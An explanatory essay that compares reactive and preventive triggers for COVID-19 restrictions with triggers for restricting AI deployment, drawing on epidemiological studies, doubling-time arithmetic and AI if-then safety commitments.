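# Reactive and Preventive Triggers in Pandemic Restrictions and AI Deployment Restrictions

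## Triggers, indicators and delays: the terms of the comparison

A trigger is a rule or habit by which an observed signal sets off a restriction. Health authorities use triggers in epidemics, as when a school district closes its classrooms after the first confirmed cases among pupils. AI developers and regulators use them when a test result or an accident leads them to hold back an AI model or limit who may use it. Since 2020, writers on AI have drawn lessons from COVID-19. Some argue that most governments restricted movement only after cases had begun to climb, and warn that society may be just as late with AI. This warning rests on the claims that governments acted late, that the delay caused harm, and that dangerous AI resembles an epidemic in the ways that made delay harmful.

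A reactive trigger acts only after the harm is visible and growing, while a preventive trigger acts on a sign that people expect to come before the harm.

### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a town closes its riverside road whenever the river floods. The river rises, a gauge records its height, and the reading passes a mark the council chose. An official then orders the closure, and a crew puts up barriers and removes them some days later. Every trigger has the same parts: something grows, someone measures a signal, the signal crosses a threshold, someone decides, a restriction takes effect, and later it ends.

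The council's trigger is reactive if it waits until there is water on the road. A preventive trigger could rely on a gauge twenty miles upstream, where the river rises half a day sooner. The upstream gauge is a leading indicator, a measurement that tends to change before the outcome of concern does. The number of cars towed out of the water is a lagging indicator, which changes only after the outcome has begun. The response lag is the time from the start of the harm until the restriction takes effect, here from the first water on the road until the barriers are up. Sometimes the crew will respond to the upstream gauge for nothing, because the flood spreads into fields before it reaches the town. This is a false alarm, in which the trigger fires when no serious harm would have followed. A driver who stalls in the water and wades out unhurt has had a near miss, an event that could have caused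 serious harm but did not.

Control engineers have a compact way of writing this down. Van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, describe the signal on day t as

y(t) = p × I(t − d),

where I is the true number of infected people, p is the fraction that the measurement picks up, and d is the delay in days before it does so. The policy is then a function of the signal, u(t) = f(y(t)), where u is the level of social activity, from 0 (no contact that could pass on the virus) to 1 (normal life). A threshold is the simplest choice of f: u stays at 1 while y is below the chosen level and drops once y passes it.

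The delay d depends on the indicator chosen. Van Heusden and colleagues set it at 14 days for hospital occupancy and 2 days for fast public testing. In their simulated outbreak, which began with 100 newly exposed people, using fast testing instead of hospital occupancy cut the cumulative burden of infection by 80% and the total amount of restriction by 6.7%. An earlier signal does not necessarily mean more restriction, at least when it is as reliable as the later one.

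American influenza planning has the same parts. Qualls, Levitt and colleagues wrote *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017) for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The guidelines list rising absence and the first laboratory-confirmed cases among pupils or staff as possible signals for closing schools, and hospital admissions and deaths as signals for keeping measures in place. A death reflects an infection caught well before, so it is a poor prompt for starting a closure but useful confirmation that the danger was real. State and local officials decide, with CDC guidance on how severe the pandemic is. The agency expected to need four to eight weeks or longer to gather enough data for a refined assessment of severity. Officials then withdraw the more disruptive measures as the wave recedes.

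Many triggers are unwritten habits, so researchers have to infer the threshold from what governments did. That threshold can change over time. *A year of living distantly* (Phillips, Zhang and Petherick, 2021) found that most governments that issued several stay-at-home orders issued the later ones at higher case counts than the first. Phillips and colleagues call this desensitisation, the tendency to impose each new restriction at a higher level of the signal than the last.

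### Doubling times and reproduction numbers

The doubling time, T, is the number of days a growing quantity takes to double. If growth is steady, a quantity that starts at N reaches N × 2^(t/T) after t days. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments intervened. It also found that a new restriction typically took at least nine days to affect the figures. Nine days is three doublings, so cases could grow eightfold before anyone could tell whether the restriction was working.

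Most of those nine days came from the way countries counted cases. From 13 March 2020, Britain told people with symptoms to stay at home and tested them only if they later needed hospital treatment. A new infection therefore entered the count after roughly five days of incubation, five more before hospital admission, and the wait for a test result. The response lag consists of this detection delay plus the time spent deciding on a restriction and putting it into force.

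Public discussion in 2020 focused more on the reproduction number. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible and no controls are in place. The effective reproduction number is the same average under present conditions, and the epidemic grows when it is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021), in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, write it as S × (1 − c) × R0, where S is the share of the population still susceptible and c is the share of transmission that a restriction blocks. If R0 is 2.5 and a restriction blocks 80% of transmission, the effective number is 0.5 when everyone is susceptible.

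R0 therefore indicates how much transmission a restriction has to prevent, but not how soon. In an example from Pellis and colleagues, an early estimate put R0 at 2.2 for an epidemic doubling every 7.4 days, but the same R0 fits an epidemic doubling every three and a half days under different assumptions about when people are infectious. The timing of a trigger depends instead on the doubling time and the delay.

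### Measuring a restriction

Mobility restrictions limit where people may go, through measures such as travel bans, curfews and, at the strict end, stay-at-home orders. The category that Phillips and colleagues analyse is wide enough to include both a night-time curfew in Zimbabwe and a reported militarised lockdown in Rwanda.

To compare countries, researchers mostly use the stringency index, a score from 0 to 100 for how strict a government's COVID-19 closures and restrictions were. It comes from the Oxford tracker, which Hale, Angrist and colleagues describe in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*. The index is a plain average of nine scores, eight for closure and containment policies and one for public information campaigns. Volunteers grade each policy on a short scale and take off half a point if it applies to only part of the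 country. The tracker then converts the result to a score out of 100. Stay-at-home orders, for example, are graded from 0 to 3. A level 2 order scores 67 if it is nationwide, which adds about 7 points to the overall index, and 50 if it covers one region, which adds about 6.

The index records rules but does not measure how well governments enforced them or how far people complied. Britain and France received the same grade for their stay-at-home orders in spring 2020, although French residents had to fill in a form to leave the house and British residents did not. Researchers use location data from mobile phones to measure behaviour. The difference between rules and behaviour matters for any claim about lateness, since people may stay at home before a government orders it, or ignore the order when it comes.

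### The corresponding terms in AI

A deployment restriction limits the use of an AI system outside the laboratory. A developer may withhold a model, release it to a few vetted users, or release it with safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests.

The signal for such a restriction can come from an evaluation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or likely impact, before or after release. Capability evaluations assess what a system can do, and the relevant ones here test for dangerous abilities such as helping with a cyberattack. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards or limits are due.

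An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified measure, such as restricting deployment, if a model reaches a specified capability. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If a model has that ability, the developer must ensure that determined users cannot extract such advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model. A developer that cannot yet do both must not deploy or even store the model. Such commitments are now common in the industry. Bengio and colleagues count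 twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and such frameworks typically take the if-then form.

Nobody can test this threshold directly, because the ideal experiment would have novices build real weapons. Evaluators instead use laboratory work on a harmless organism or, far more often, written questions on biology and chemistry. These substitutes are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably well short of the threshold, but one that passes may not have reached it. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace primer therefore describes a buffer, in which the developer acts when tests suggest that the capability is near rather than waiting until it is clearly present.

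The signal can also come from harm that has already happened. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates AI incidents, which are actual harms, from AI hazards, which are potential ones. Its definition of an incident covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A rule triggered by incidents is reactive with respect to those harms.

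### Reactive to which harm?

The same trigger can be reactive to one harm and preventive of another, so calling it reactive without naming the harm is incomplete. A government that imposes a lockdown when hospital admissions rise is reacting to infections that happened days or weeks earlier. If beds are still free, the same lockdown may also prevent hospital overload.

| Signal that sets off the restriction | Harm already under way | Harm that may still be preventable |
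|---|---|---|
| Hospitals filling in a neighbouring country | Illness abroad | An outbreak at home |
| First confirmed local cases | Some infection | Widespread infection |
| Rising hospital admissions | Infection and severe illness | Hospital overload |
| A model nearing a capability threshold | Possibly none | Misuse of the capability |
| A minor AI incident | The harm in that incident | A larger harm of the same kind |

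How well a late signal can protect against a later harm depends on the margin between them. Van Heusden and colleagues simulated a rule that used only hospital numbers to revise restrictions every two weeks. They tested it on 400 versions of the epidemic, with R0 from 1.04 to 5.18 and a delay from infection to hospital of 4 to 28 days. After the first two months, infections stayed below 550 in every run. Under a fixed plan that ignored incoming data, they passed 13,500 in 40% of runs. The rule's target was 20 hospital patients, so it began to tighten restrictions long before any plausible overload. The result also depends on two strong assumptions, that restrictions at full strength can stop the virus and that officials follow the rule. Still, it shows that a trigger can react to infection and keep an epidemic small.

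The 2020 record has to be read the same way because, as Hale and colleagues report, most countries suddenly tightened restrictions before their tenth recorded death. The ambiguity is greater in AI, because a developer that acts on an evaluation is reacting to a capability that already exists, but a capability is not yet a harm, and the misuse people fear may come much later or never.

### The question in testable form

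It is hard to tell whether a restriction came too late, because governments that act early usually differ from those that act late in other ways too, such as how strict their rules are and how long they last. A fair test keeps the restriction the same and measures whether triggering it earlier lowers total harm, including the harm from restrictions that prove unnecessary.

A little notation shows what an answer requires. Let P be the probability that serious harm is coming, C the cost of the restriction each time someone imposes it, and F the probability that the trigger fires when no serious harm is coming. Suppose that both the early and the late trigger fire whenever the danger is real. The early trigger is then better if

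P × (harm avoided by acting earlier) > (1 − P) × (increase in F) × C.

The left side is the benefit when the danger is real, and the right side is the harm from the extra false alarms. Someone who thinks the danger is likely and the restriction does little harm will want an early trigger. Someone who thinks the danger is unlikely and the restriction does a lot of harm will want to wait, even if the two agree about everything that happened in 2020. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting early risks entrenching measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed.

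Van Heusden and colleagues ran almost exactly the required test, though only for pandemic restrictions. They simulated three plans over 125 days, each with 400 initial infections and the same average level of restriction, so that only the timing differed. The daily counts of infected people added up to 48,516 under steady restrictions, 95,174 when restrictions were relaxed first and tightened later, and 34,821 when they were tightened first.

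The case for acting early depends on which harm the government wants to reduce and whether it can keep the restriction going. Di Lauro and colleagues modelled a single short restriction that a government can neither extend nor repeat. Such a restriction, if imposed at the first sign of infection, mainly postpones the epidemic, because almost everyone is still susceptible when it ends and the virus then spreads much as it would have done. In their model, the government should wait until close to the peak to minimise total infections, start somewhat sooner to minimise the largest number of people ill at once, and start immediately to gain time.

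Delay is most useful when the time gained is used to prepare. Di Lauro and colleagues favour restricting early if treatments, contact tracing or a vaccine are on the way. The if-then commitment follows the same logic, because the developer holds the model back until the safeguard is ready. An AI pause with a fixed end date and no work on safeguards would be closer to a short lockdown that only postpones the epidemic. For some AI risks, an early trigger may not be possible. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace primer acknowledges that harms that build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and that noticing them and reacting may be the best anyone can do.

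## What governments were reacting to in 2020

Researchers have tested the claim that governments restricted movement only after cases had risen, using records of cases, deaths and rules for most of the world's countries. The claim fits the later waves, when governments mostly tightened rules as infections and deaths at home increased, but it is a poor fit for March 2020, when most governments imposed their first strict rules.

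### Did restrictions follow cases and deaths?

*The Great Lockdown*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) chapter by Caselli, Grigoli and colleagues (2020), estimates how much lockdowns reduced movement and how much people stayed at home voluntarily. It uses daily data for 128 countries from early February to mid-July 2020. For each country, it relates a mobile-phone index of movement to the strictness of the rules, the number of new cases and the previous week's movement. A full lockdown cut movement by about 25% within a week, holding cases constant, while a doubling of daily cases cut it by about 2% after a month if restrictions did not change.

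Caselli and colleagues control for the number of cases because they expect governments to impose lockdowns when health risks become acute, which is also when frightened people stay home. They assume this link without testing it, and because their regression explains movement, it cannot show what led a government to act.

The IMF's technical annex reports that a quarter of the countries in its sample reached their strictest level of restriction within 20 days of their first recorded case, and half did so within a month. The rest took between a month and a half and four months. Nearly all the countries reached that level before daily cases rose to one per 10,000 people. By that measure, governments acted while the recorded epidemic was still small, but if cases doubled every three days, as Pellis and colleagues estimated for Europe, they could have grown a hundredfold in 20 days.

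Caselli and colleagues also compared regions within 15 large economies that had imposed national lockdowns after severe local outbreaks. They excluded each country's worst-hit region, and any other region with more than a fifth of the national cases, and found that movement also fell sharply in the remaining regions. For a region with few infections, such a lockdown was preventive, although the national government was reacting to illness elsewhere.

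*Drivers of COVID-19 policy stringency in 175 countries and territories* (Jalloh, Zeebari and colleagues, 2022) measured how much policy stringency rose, within about a week, for each extra case or death per 100,000 people. It adjusted for differences in national income and health spending.

| Period | Extra stringency per death per 100,000 | Extra stringency per case per 100,000 | Median stringency |
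|---|---|---|---|
| March to August 2020 | 2.1 points | 0.11 points | 69 |
| September 2020 to February 2021 | 1.3 points | 0.02 points | 56 |
| March to August 2021 | 0.7 points | 0.02 points | 55 |

Jalloh and colleagues conclude that policy followed deaths more closely than it followed cases. The comparison depends partly on the units, since deaths are much rarer than confirmed cases and each one indicates a larger outbreak. Still, a reactive trigger would produce this association with deaths, because deaths are a lagging indicator.

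But the early figure is small. In a country of 60 million people, one death per 100,000 means 600 deaths, and 2.1 points is less than a third of what a nationwide stay-at-home order adds to the index. Deaths at that rate cannot explain why governments went from almost no restrictions to near-total closure in a few weeks. The model may understate the change, because it gives each country its own smooth trend over the six months, and that trend can absorb much of a sudden rise.

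The association between deaths and restrictions also varied widely by region. Between March and August 2020, one death per 100,000 was associated with about 2 extra points in Europe, 25 in Africa and 97 in the Western Pacific, where the margin of error ran from 34 to 159. The Americas showed no clear association, and in the Eastern Mediterranean more deaths were associated with looser rules. The Western Pacific figure probably reflects strict rules in places where hardly anyone had died, which suggests that governments there were acting on some other signal. It cannot describe a literal response to deaths, because the scale stops at 100.

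Redlin (2022), in *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19*, found a weaker correlation over a longer period. (NPIs, or non-pharmaceutical interventions, are measures other than drugs or vaccines, such as school closures.) Across 173 countries from January 2020 to October 2021, the correlation between stringency and new cases was 0.15, which means that one accounted for about 2% of the variation in the other. When Redlin added vaccination rates and allowed for fixed differences between countries, the share of variation accounted for rose to about a third. That estimate uses only days with vaccination figures, so it mostly describes 2021.

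Ministers often cited the capacity of their health systems to justify the timing of later lockdowns, so hospital figures might explain more than cases and deaths do, but few countries kept the records needed to test this. In *A comparative analysis of the effects of containment policies*, Podrecca, Parimbelli and colleagues (2023) wanted to model policy together with cases, deaths, and hospital and intensive-care admissions in Europe during 2020. Only five of 29 countries had complete figures, and the team could add four more by estimating the missing data. Most global studies therefore use cases and deaths, and cannot test whether governments acted on hospital capacity, which many officials said they were watching.

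### Prediction and cause

Infections and restrictions can be weakly correlated even when governments are responding to the epidemic. Rising infections lead to stricter rules, and stricter rules lower infections, so the two effects partly cancel out in the data. Economists often try to separate such effects by their order in time. Under a definition the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969, X "Granger-causes" Y if past values of X improve a forecast of Y that already uses Y's own past values.

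López-Mendoza, González-Álvarez and Montañés (2024), in *Assessing the effectiveness of international government responses to the COVID-19 pandemic*, applied this test to the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. They used weekly figures from 22 March 2020 to 29 August 2021. In their model, cases, deaths and policy each depend on the previous two weeks of all three. Without the terms for deaths and for fixed differences between countries, the equation for cases is

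cases(t) = a₁ × cases(t − 1) + a₂ × cases(t − 2) + b₁ × policy(t − 1) + b₂ × policy(t − 2) + error.

If b₁ and b₂ are both zero, past policy does not help predict cases. A matching equation with policy on the left tests whether past cases help predict policy.

López-Mendoza and colleagues mainly measured policy with Oxford's government response index, which adds testing, masks, vaccination and economic support to the closures in the stringency index. Past cases clearly helped to predict this index, with a test statistic of 25.4, where about 6 is enough for significance at the 5% level. Past policy did not significantly help to predict cases, with a statistic of 3.8. When they used the stringency index instead, policy did help to predict cases, but the result was barely significant, at 6.4, and disappeared when they repeated the test on week-to-week changes. They conclude that governments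 followed the pandemic more than they led it, and that government measures had limited effect.

The conclusion about following is stronger than the one about effect, because Granger causality only tests whether one thing helps to forecast another. A government that foresees a wave and closes schools beforehand could seem to have caused the wave. The test can also miss a real cause. In a house with a good thermostat, the boiler burns more fuel in cold weather and the room stays at 20 degrees. A record of fuel use and room temperature would show no connection between them, even though the boiler keeps the room warm.

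Reactive policy creates this thermostat problem. If every government set its restrictions by a fixed formula from the latest case count, past policy would add nothing to a forecast that already used past cases, however many infections the restrictions had prevented. The more mechanically governments react, the less we can learn from this test about whether the restrictions worked. López-Mendoza and colleagues accept that nobody can observe what would have happened without the measures, and write that closures did help to control the epidemic, especially at the beginning.

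Other researchers have found influence in both directions. In *What is the relationship between government response and COVID-19 pandemics*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used daily data for 118 countries and found that stringency and the epidemic each helped to predict the other. Stricter rules reduced confirmed cases most after 14 to 21 days. In Asian countries, stringency helped to predict deaths but not the reverse, as one would expect if those governments acted before deaths rose. *Deaths, Countermeasures, and Obedience* covers France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States from March 2020 to March 2022. In all six, stringency helped to predict excess mortality (deaths above the normal level) one to four weeks later.

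Part of the disagreement may come from how many weeks of past policy each model includes. The IMF's annex estimates that cases begin to fall three to four weeks after a lockdown, so a model that includes only two weeks could miss much of that effect.

These tests also provide little evidence about the first decision to restrict. By 22 March 2020, when the OECD sample begins, Italy had been under national lockdown for twelve days and many other governments had already closed schools and workplaces. According to its abstract, Yang and colleagues' paper uses data from 1 January to 13 April 2021. Both studies mainly describe how governments adjusted existing restrictions.

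### March 2020 and the example of other countries

Almost every country first imposed strict rules in March 2020, mostly in the third and fourth weeks, just after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. Phillips and colleagues report that nine in ten countries scored between 0 and 25 on the stringency index at the start of the month, and nine in ten scored between 45 and 95 by the end. Most countries had not recorded any COVID-19 deaths when they tightened their rules. Of the 186 countries assessed, 72, including Georgia, Uganda and Jordan, had still not recorded a domestic outbreak above 50 cases a day by June, but eased their precautionary rules anyway.

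Because deaths lag infections and tests were scarce, some governments that seemed to act early may have acted late. The 72 countries are better evidence of preventive action, because a large hidden epidemic would probably have been detected by June. It is still unclear whether their closures were false alarms, since the closures may have kept the outbreaks small.

How early a government seems to have acted also depends on the measure. In most countries, public information campaigns and travel controls came first, then closures of schools and public events. Stay-at-home orders tended to come last, weeks or months after the first measures. *The sooner, the better* groups countries by the state of their outbreak when they acted. Some countries closed schools or banned public events before they had recorded any cases. The earliest full lockdowns in its data came after the first case but before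 the first death.

If deaths at home did not prompt most of these rules, other governments' decisions may have. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 36 OECD countries from 15 January to 30 March 2020, a period that includes the first decisions. It estimates how quickly each government adopted each of several nationwide measures, such as closing schools or restricting domestic travel, after the country's first confirmed case. Each additional country in the same region that had already adopted a measure raised the daily rate of adoption by about 32%. The model assumes this effect compounds, so four such countries would roughly triple the rate (1.32⁴ ≈ 3).

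Sebhatu and colleagues found that a country's own death rate was a poor predictor of whether it adopted restrictions. The main results did not change when they used confirmed cases instead of deaths or accounted for the WHO's declaration. Almost 80% of OECD countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks, even though their outbreaks, hospitals and populations differed widely. The researchers suggest that the measures may have been preventive steps rather than reactions to a national epidemic.

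They explain the pattern mainly as mimicry under uncertainty, in which a government follows others to avoid looking slow. That would be a poor trigger, because a neighbour's decision to close schools carries little information if the neighbour was also copying. A government may instead follow its neighbours because their hospitals are filling up and it expects its own to be next, treating the foreign outbreak as an early warning. The main model cannot distinguish these motives, because it controls for domestic deaths but not deaths in neighbouring countries, and the virus was usually spreading between countries when restrictions were.

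Fakir and Bharati (2021), in *Pandemic catch-22*, favour the view that governments acted in anticipation. To estimate what restrictions achieved in 127 countries, they needed a factor that affected a government's rules but did not depend on its own outbreak, and they chose the stringency of rules in the rest of the world. They reason that governments could not know what was coming and so judged it from events abroad. This is an assumption about motives, but it fits the timing of restrictions in March better than a response to domestic deaths does.

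Distant outbreaks seem to have had much less influence. China's epidemic was known in January, and France, Japan, Thailand and the United States had reported cases by the end of that month, yet most governments had imposed very few restrictions by the start of March. Between 26 February and 1 April, weekly recorded cases worldwide grew from 5,700 to 479,000. The regional pattern that Sebhatu and colleagues found suggests one reason for the delay. Ministers may have treated an outbreak in a nearby, similar country as a sign of what was coming to their own, and discounted more distant ones.

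### Why similar outbreaks led to different rules

The drawbacks of a restriction affect how readily a government imposes it. Sebhatu and colleagues found that more democratic countries adopted measures more slowly, though they were also more likely to follow their neighbours. Countries with more hospital beds were also slower, which makes sense if ministers most wanted to avoid overloaded hospitals, because spare beds gave them more time before hospitals filled up.

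Redlin found that richer countries reacted faster but with milder rules, while poorer countries took longer and then imposed stricter ones. Her review also cites Frey and colleagues, who found that a doubling of cases was associated with a 17% larger increase in stringency in authoritarian countries than in democracies. Two governments with the same case count could therefore respond quite differently, and their responses would be weak evidence of how dangerous they thought the virus was.

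*Mobility and Policy Responses During the COVID-19 Pandemic in 2020* (2022), a study of countries outside the advanced economies, found that rules were less stringent where people moved about more. This is surprising because movement spreads the virus and so increases the benefit of restricting it. The proposed explanation is that restrictions do more economic and political harm where people are more mobile. The association was clear for trips to shops and workplaces but weaker for movement connected with protests, which suggests that governments gave business interests more weight than other civil concerns.

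Strict rules keep people at home, which would produce the same pattern even if governments paid no attention to movement. To isolate the governments' response, the study uses rainfall, which keeps people indoors but should have no other effect on pandemic policy. Any change in policy that follows a rainy spell should therefore be a response to the change in movement. When rain increased time spent at home by one standard deviation, stringency rose by about half a standard deviation.

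Using rainfall addresses which way causation runs, but it makes the broader claim about mobile societies harder to support, because the mobility figures measure changes from each country's own level in January and early February 2020, and a wet week alters them only briefly. *Mobility and Policy Responses During the COVID-19 Pandemic in 2020* better supports the narrower claim that governments restricted more readily when people were already staying in. If so, governments were responding to how easy a restriction would be as well as how much it was needed.

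### Desensitisation after the first wave

By the summer of 2020, governments were no longer responding in the same way. In Europe, the share of countries with a stay-at-home order fell from over 60% in April to 5% by midsummer, and briefly to zero in early October. A dozen European countries then imposed orders in the last 15 days of October, as cases climbed. These governments were now reacting to their own outbreaks, and most let case counts rise higher before acting than they had in March.

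Phillips and colleagues studied countries that issued more than one stay-at-home order between January 2020 and March 2021. They compared the number of confirmed daily cases at each new order with the number at the first, and left out countries that had 10 or fewer cases a day when they first acted. The Philippines shows the usual pattern. It issued its first order on 15 March 2020, at 19 cases a day. The second came in June, at about 560, and the third in October, at about 2,500, roughly 130 times the number at the first. Britain and Lebanon followed a similar course.

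Australia, by contrast, acted at lower case counts over time. It issued its first order at about 330 cases a day, brought transmission down to very low levels, and then imposed new orders at 60, 19 and finally 5 cases a day. Several of its orders in early 2021 lasted less than a week, just long enough for contact tracers to find and isolate everyone linked to a new cluster. Almost all the countries that began acting at lower case counts had averaged 100 or fewer cases a day since April 2020.

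Locking down at five cases is practical only where case numbers are usually low. A country with 2,000 cases on an ordinary day would be locked down permanently. The rule also needs reliable testing. Australia, Vietnam and New Zealand found one infection for every 500 to 1,000 tests, compared with one for every five to ten in Colombia, Mozambique and Indonesia. When testing is that limited, many infections go uncounted and officials cannot tell a cluster of five from an outbreak of hundreds.

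Governments may have acted at higher case counts later in 2020 for reasons other than "desensitisation", or becoming numb to the danger. Many countries expanded testing during the year, so 2,500 confirmed cases in October need not mean 130 times as many infections as 19 in March. The first orders are also an unusual baseline. If a government acted in March because its neighbours did, its own case count had little to do with the decision, and nearly any later order would look less sensitive by comparison.

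Better testing does not seem to be the whole explanation. Jalloh and colleagues found that the response to deaths weakened too, and death counts depend less than case counts on how many people get tested. The response to deaths had already fallen from 2.1 points to 1.3 in the period from September 2020 to February 2021, before most countries had vaccinated many people.

Ministers had also seen the harm lockdowns caused. In September 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, warned that a second lockdown would be disastrous for the economy and promised to do everything possible to prevent one. Other leaders worried about fatigue, poor compliance or human rights. Theorists had proposed reasons to delay on purpose, such as learning more about the virus or splitting one large peak in hospital admissions into two smaller ones, but Phillips and colleagues did not see any government deliberately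 following such a plan. A higher threshold may therefore reflect a considered judgement that lockdowns were too harmful, or just reluctance to repeat an unpopular measure, and case counts alone are not enough to tell which.

### In what sense governments were reactive

In most countries, the first strict rules of 2020 were preventive for deaths at home but reactive to an epidemic already growing abroad. Later rules were reactive to rising infections and deaths at home, and in most countries the threshold for imposing them was also higher. Australia and a few other countries also waited for domestic cases, but they acted when there were still few enough that their orders could prevent a wider outbreak.

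Counting countries gives Georgia the same weight as the United States. Counting deaths instead would give more weight to the governments that waited longest. *The sooner, the better* reports that countries that imposed a full lockdown only after recording deaths later had peaks more than seven times as high, on average, as those that acted before any deaths. This does not prove that the delay caused the difference, but it does show that the familiar account of governments acting late fits many of the places where the first wave was worst.

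March 2020 also provides less evidence than the number of countries suggests. If a few badly hit countries acted first and the rest followed their example within weeks, the decisions of nearly 190 governments are closer to one test of how a government responds to a new danger than to 190 independent tests.

In 2020, most governments were willing to impose severe restrictions before the harm from Covid-19 had reached them, but only after it had become visible elsewhere, mainly nearby. Italy, which had one of the first large outbreaks in Europe, had no comparable neighbour to watch. Whether most governments get a similar warning about AI depends on whether its harms appear in one place well before others.

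## What a delay costs while infections are doubling

In countries such as Britain, Spain and the United States, the virus was already spreading widely when governments restricted movement in March 2020. Researchers have since estimated how many deaths those governments would have prevented by acting a few days sooner. The estimates range from no clear benefit to three-quarters fewer deaths, partly because the studies asked different questions, but all of them depend on the arithmetic of doubling infections.

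### Growth during the response lag

Over a response lag of L days, infections that double every D days grow by a factor of

2^(L/D).

If infections double every 3 days, then over a lag of 17 days the number of new infections per day grows by a factor of 2^(17/3), or about 51. Ten a day become about 510.

A lag of 17 days can build up without anyone being especially slow. *Estimating time-dependent contact* (Kamiya, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues, 2023) modelled the epidemic on the island of Ireland using published averages of 5.8 days from infection to symptoms and 5.1 days from symptoms to hospital admission. If a test result then takes two days to reach the official count, and ministers need four days to agree on an order and put it into force, the total is about 17 days.

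| Step | Days | Days since infection | Growth in infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection to symptoms | 6 | 6 | 4-fold |
| Symptoms to hospital test | 5 | 11 | 13-fold |
| Test to official count | 2 | 13 | 20-fold |
| Official count to order in force | 4 | 17 | 51-fold |

The four days of deciding at the end add more to the daily number of infections than the thirteen days of waiting for data.

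Steinegger, Granell and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, estimated that infections in Spain took 12 days to appear in the official count early in the first wave and 16 days at its peak, probably because testing services could not keep up. They also estimated that infections doubled every 2.55 days before restrictions. At that rate, infections grow 26-fold in 12 days and 77-fold in 16.

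The same lag hid the effect of Spain's lockdown, which began on 15 March. Steinegger and colleagues estimate that the effective reproduction number fell below 1 within two days. Recorded cases were still rising in late March, so the government halted all non-essential economic activity from 28 March. Infections had probably been falling for more than a week by then, and the stricter rules seem to have made little further difference.

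Missed infections add to the delay. Spain detected only about 5% of infections at first, so 100 recorded infections a day would have meant about 2,000 real ones. With a doubling time of three days, growing from 100 to 2,000 takes 13 days. A government that detects one infection in twenty and waits for a fixed number of recorded cases therefore acts 13 days later than it would if it detected every infection.

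The formula also gives the benefit of acting sooner. Infections grow until the restriction takes effect and then shrink, and if both rates are steady, the total is proportional to the number of infections on the day the trend turns. Acting x days earlier therefore avoids a share of

1 − 2^(−x/D)

of all infections in the wave. A week is worth 80% when the doubling time is three days and 50% when it is seven. This assumes that few people are immune, that the restriction works equally well whenever it starts, and that it lasts until the wave has nearly died out.

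Infections usually fall more slowly than they rose. In Spain they halved about every nine days under lockdown, so each day of unchecked growth took three and a half days of lockdown to undo. A government that delays a lockdown to spare people may therefore have to keep it in place longer.

### One week in England

In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) modelled England's epidemic across seven regions, treating care homes and hospitals separately. They fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys. They then changed the date of the 23 March 2020 lockdown in the model and counted deaths up to 1 July.

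| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

An earlier lockdown would have prevented 23,000 deaths, while a later one would have caused another 84,000. Exponential growth produces this asymmetry because each week of delay adds more infections than the week before. A later lockdown would have increased deaths by amounts ranging from 117% in London to 248% in the North East and Yorkshire, where the epidemic was less advanced, though the regional figures are very uncertain.

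The date the lockdown ended mattered less than the date it started. Knock and colleagues estimate that lifting it two weeks later would have prevented 8,300 deaths by 2 December, about a third of the number that starting it one week earlier would have prevented in the first wave alone. They estimate that lifting it two weeks sooner would have led to 9,400 more deaths, but the uncertainty interval for that figure includes zero.

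Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) give a second, much larger estimate for England in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*. They avoided most assumptions about how the virus spreads and worked directly from the growth of confirmed cases, most of them serious enough to need hospital care. Cases grew by about 21% a day until 20 to 23 March, then by about 6% a day until early April, and then shrank by about 4% a day. They attribute the first change to the official social distancing advice that took effect on 17 March and the second to the lockdown, with a delay before each showed up in the figures.

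When Arnold and colleagues simulated starting both measures a week earlier, cases by 1 June fell from about 158,000 to 41,000, a reduction of 74%. The formula gives the same answer. At 21% growth a day, cases multiply by 1.21⁷, or 3.8, in a week, so starting a week earlier leaves 1/3.8, or 26%, of the total. Starting two weeks earlier leaves 26% of 26%, or 7%, which matches their finding of a 93% reduction. The simulation also gives an uncertainty range, but its main result follows almost entirely from the growth rate in early March.

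The comparable figure from Knock and colleagues is a 47% reduction in deaths. The estimates differ mainly because Knock and colleagues moved only the lockdown earlier, whereas Arnold and colleagues also moved the advice. Many people were already keeping their distance by the third week of March, so an earlier lockdown alone replaces a week of slow growth, while moving the whole response earlier removes a week of fast growth. The growth rates from Arnold and colleagues are consistent with this, since replacing seven days of 6% growth with seven days of 4% decline multiplies later infections by 0.96⁷/1.06⁷, or almost exactly a half.

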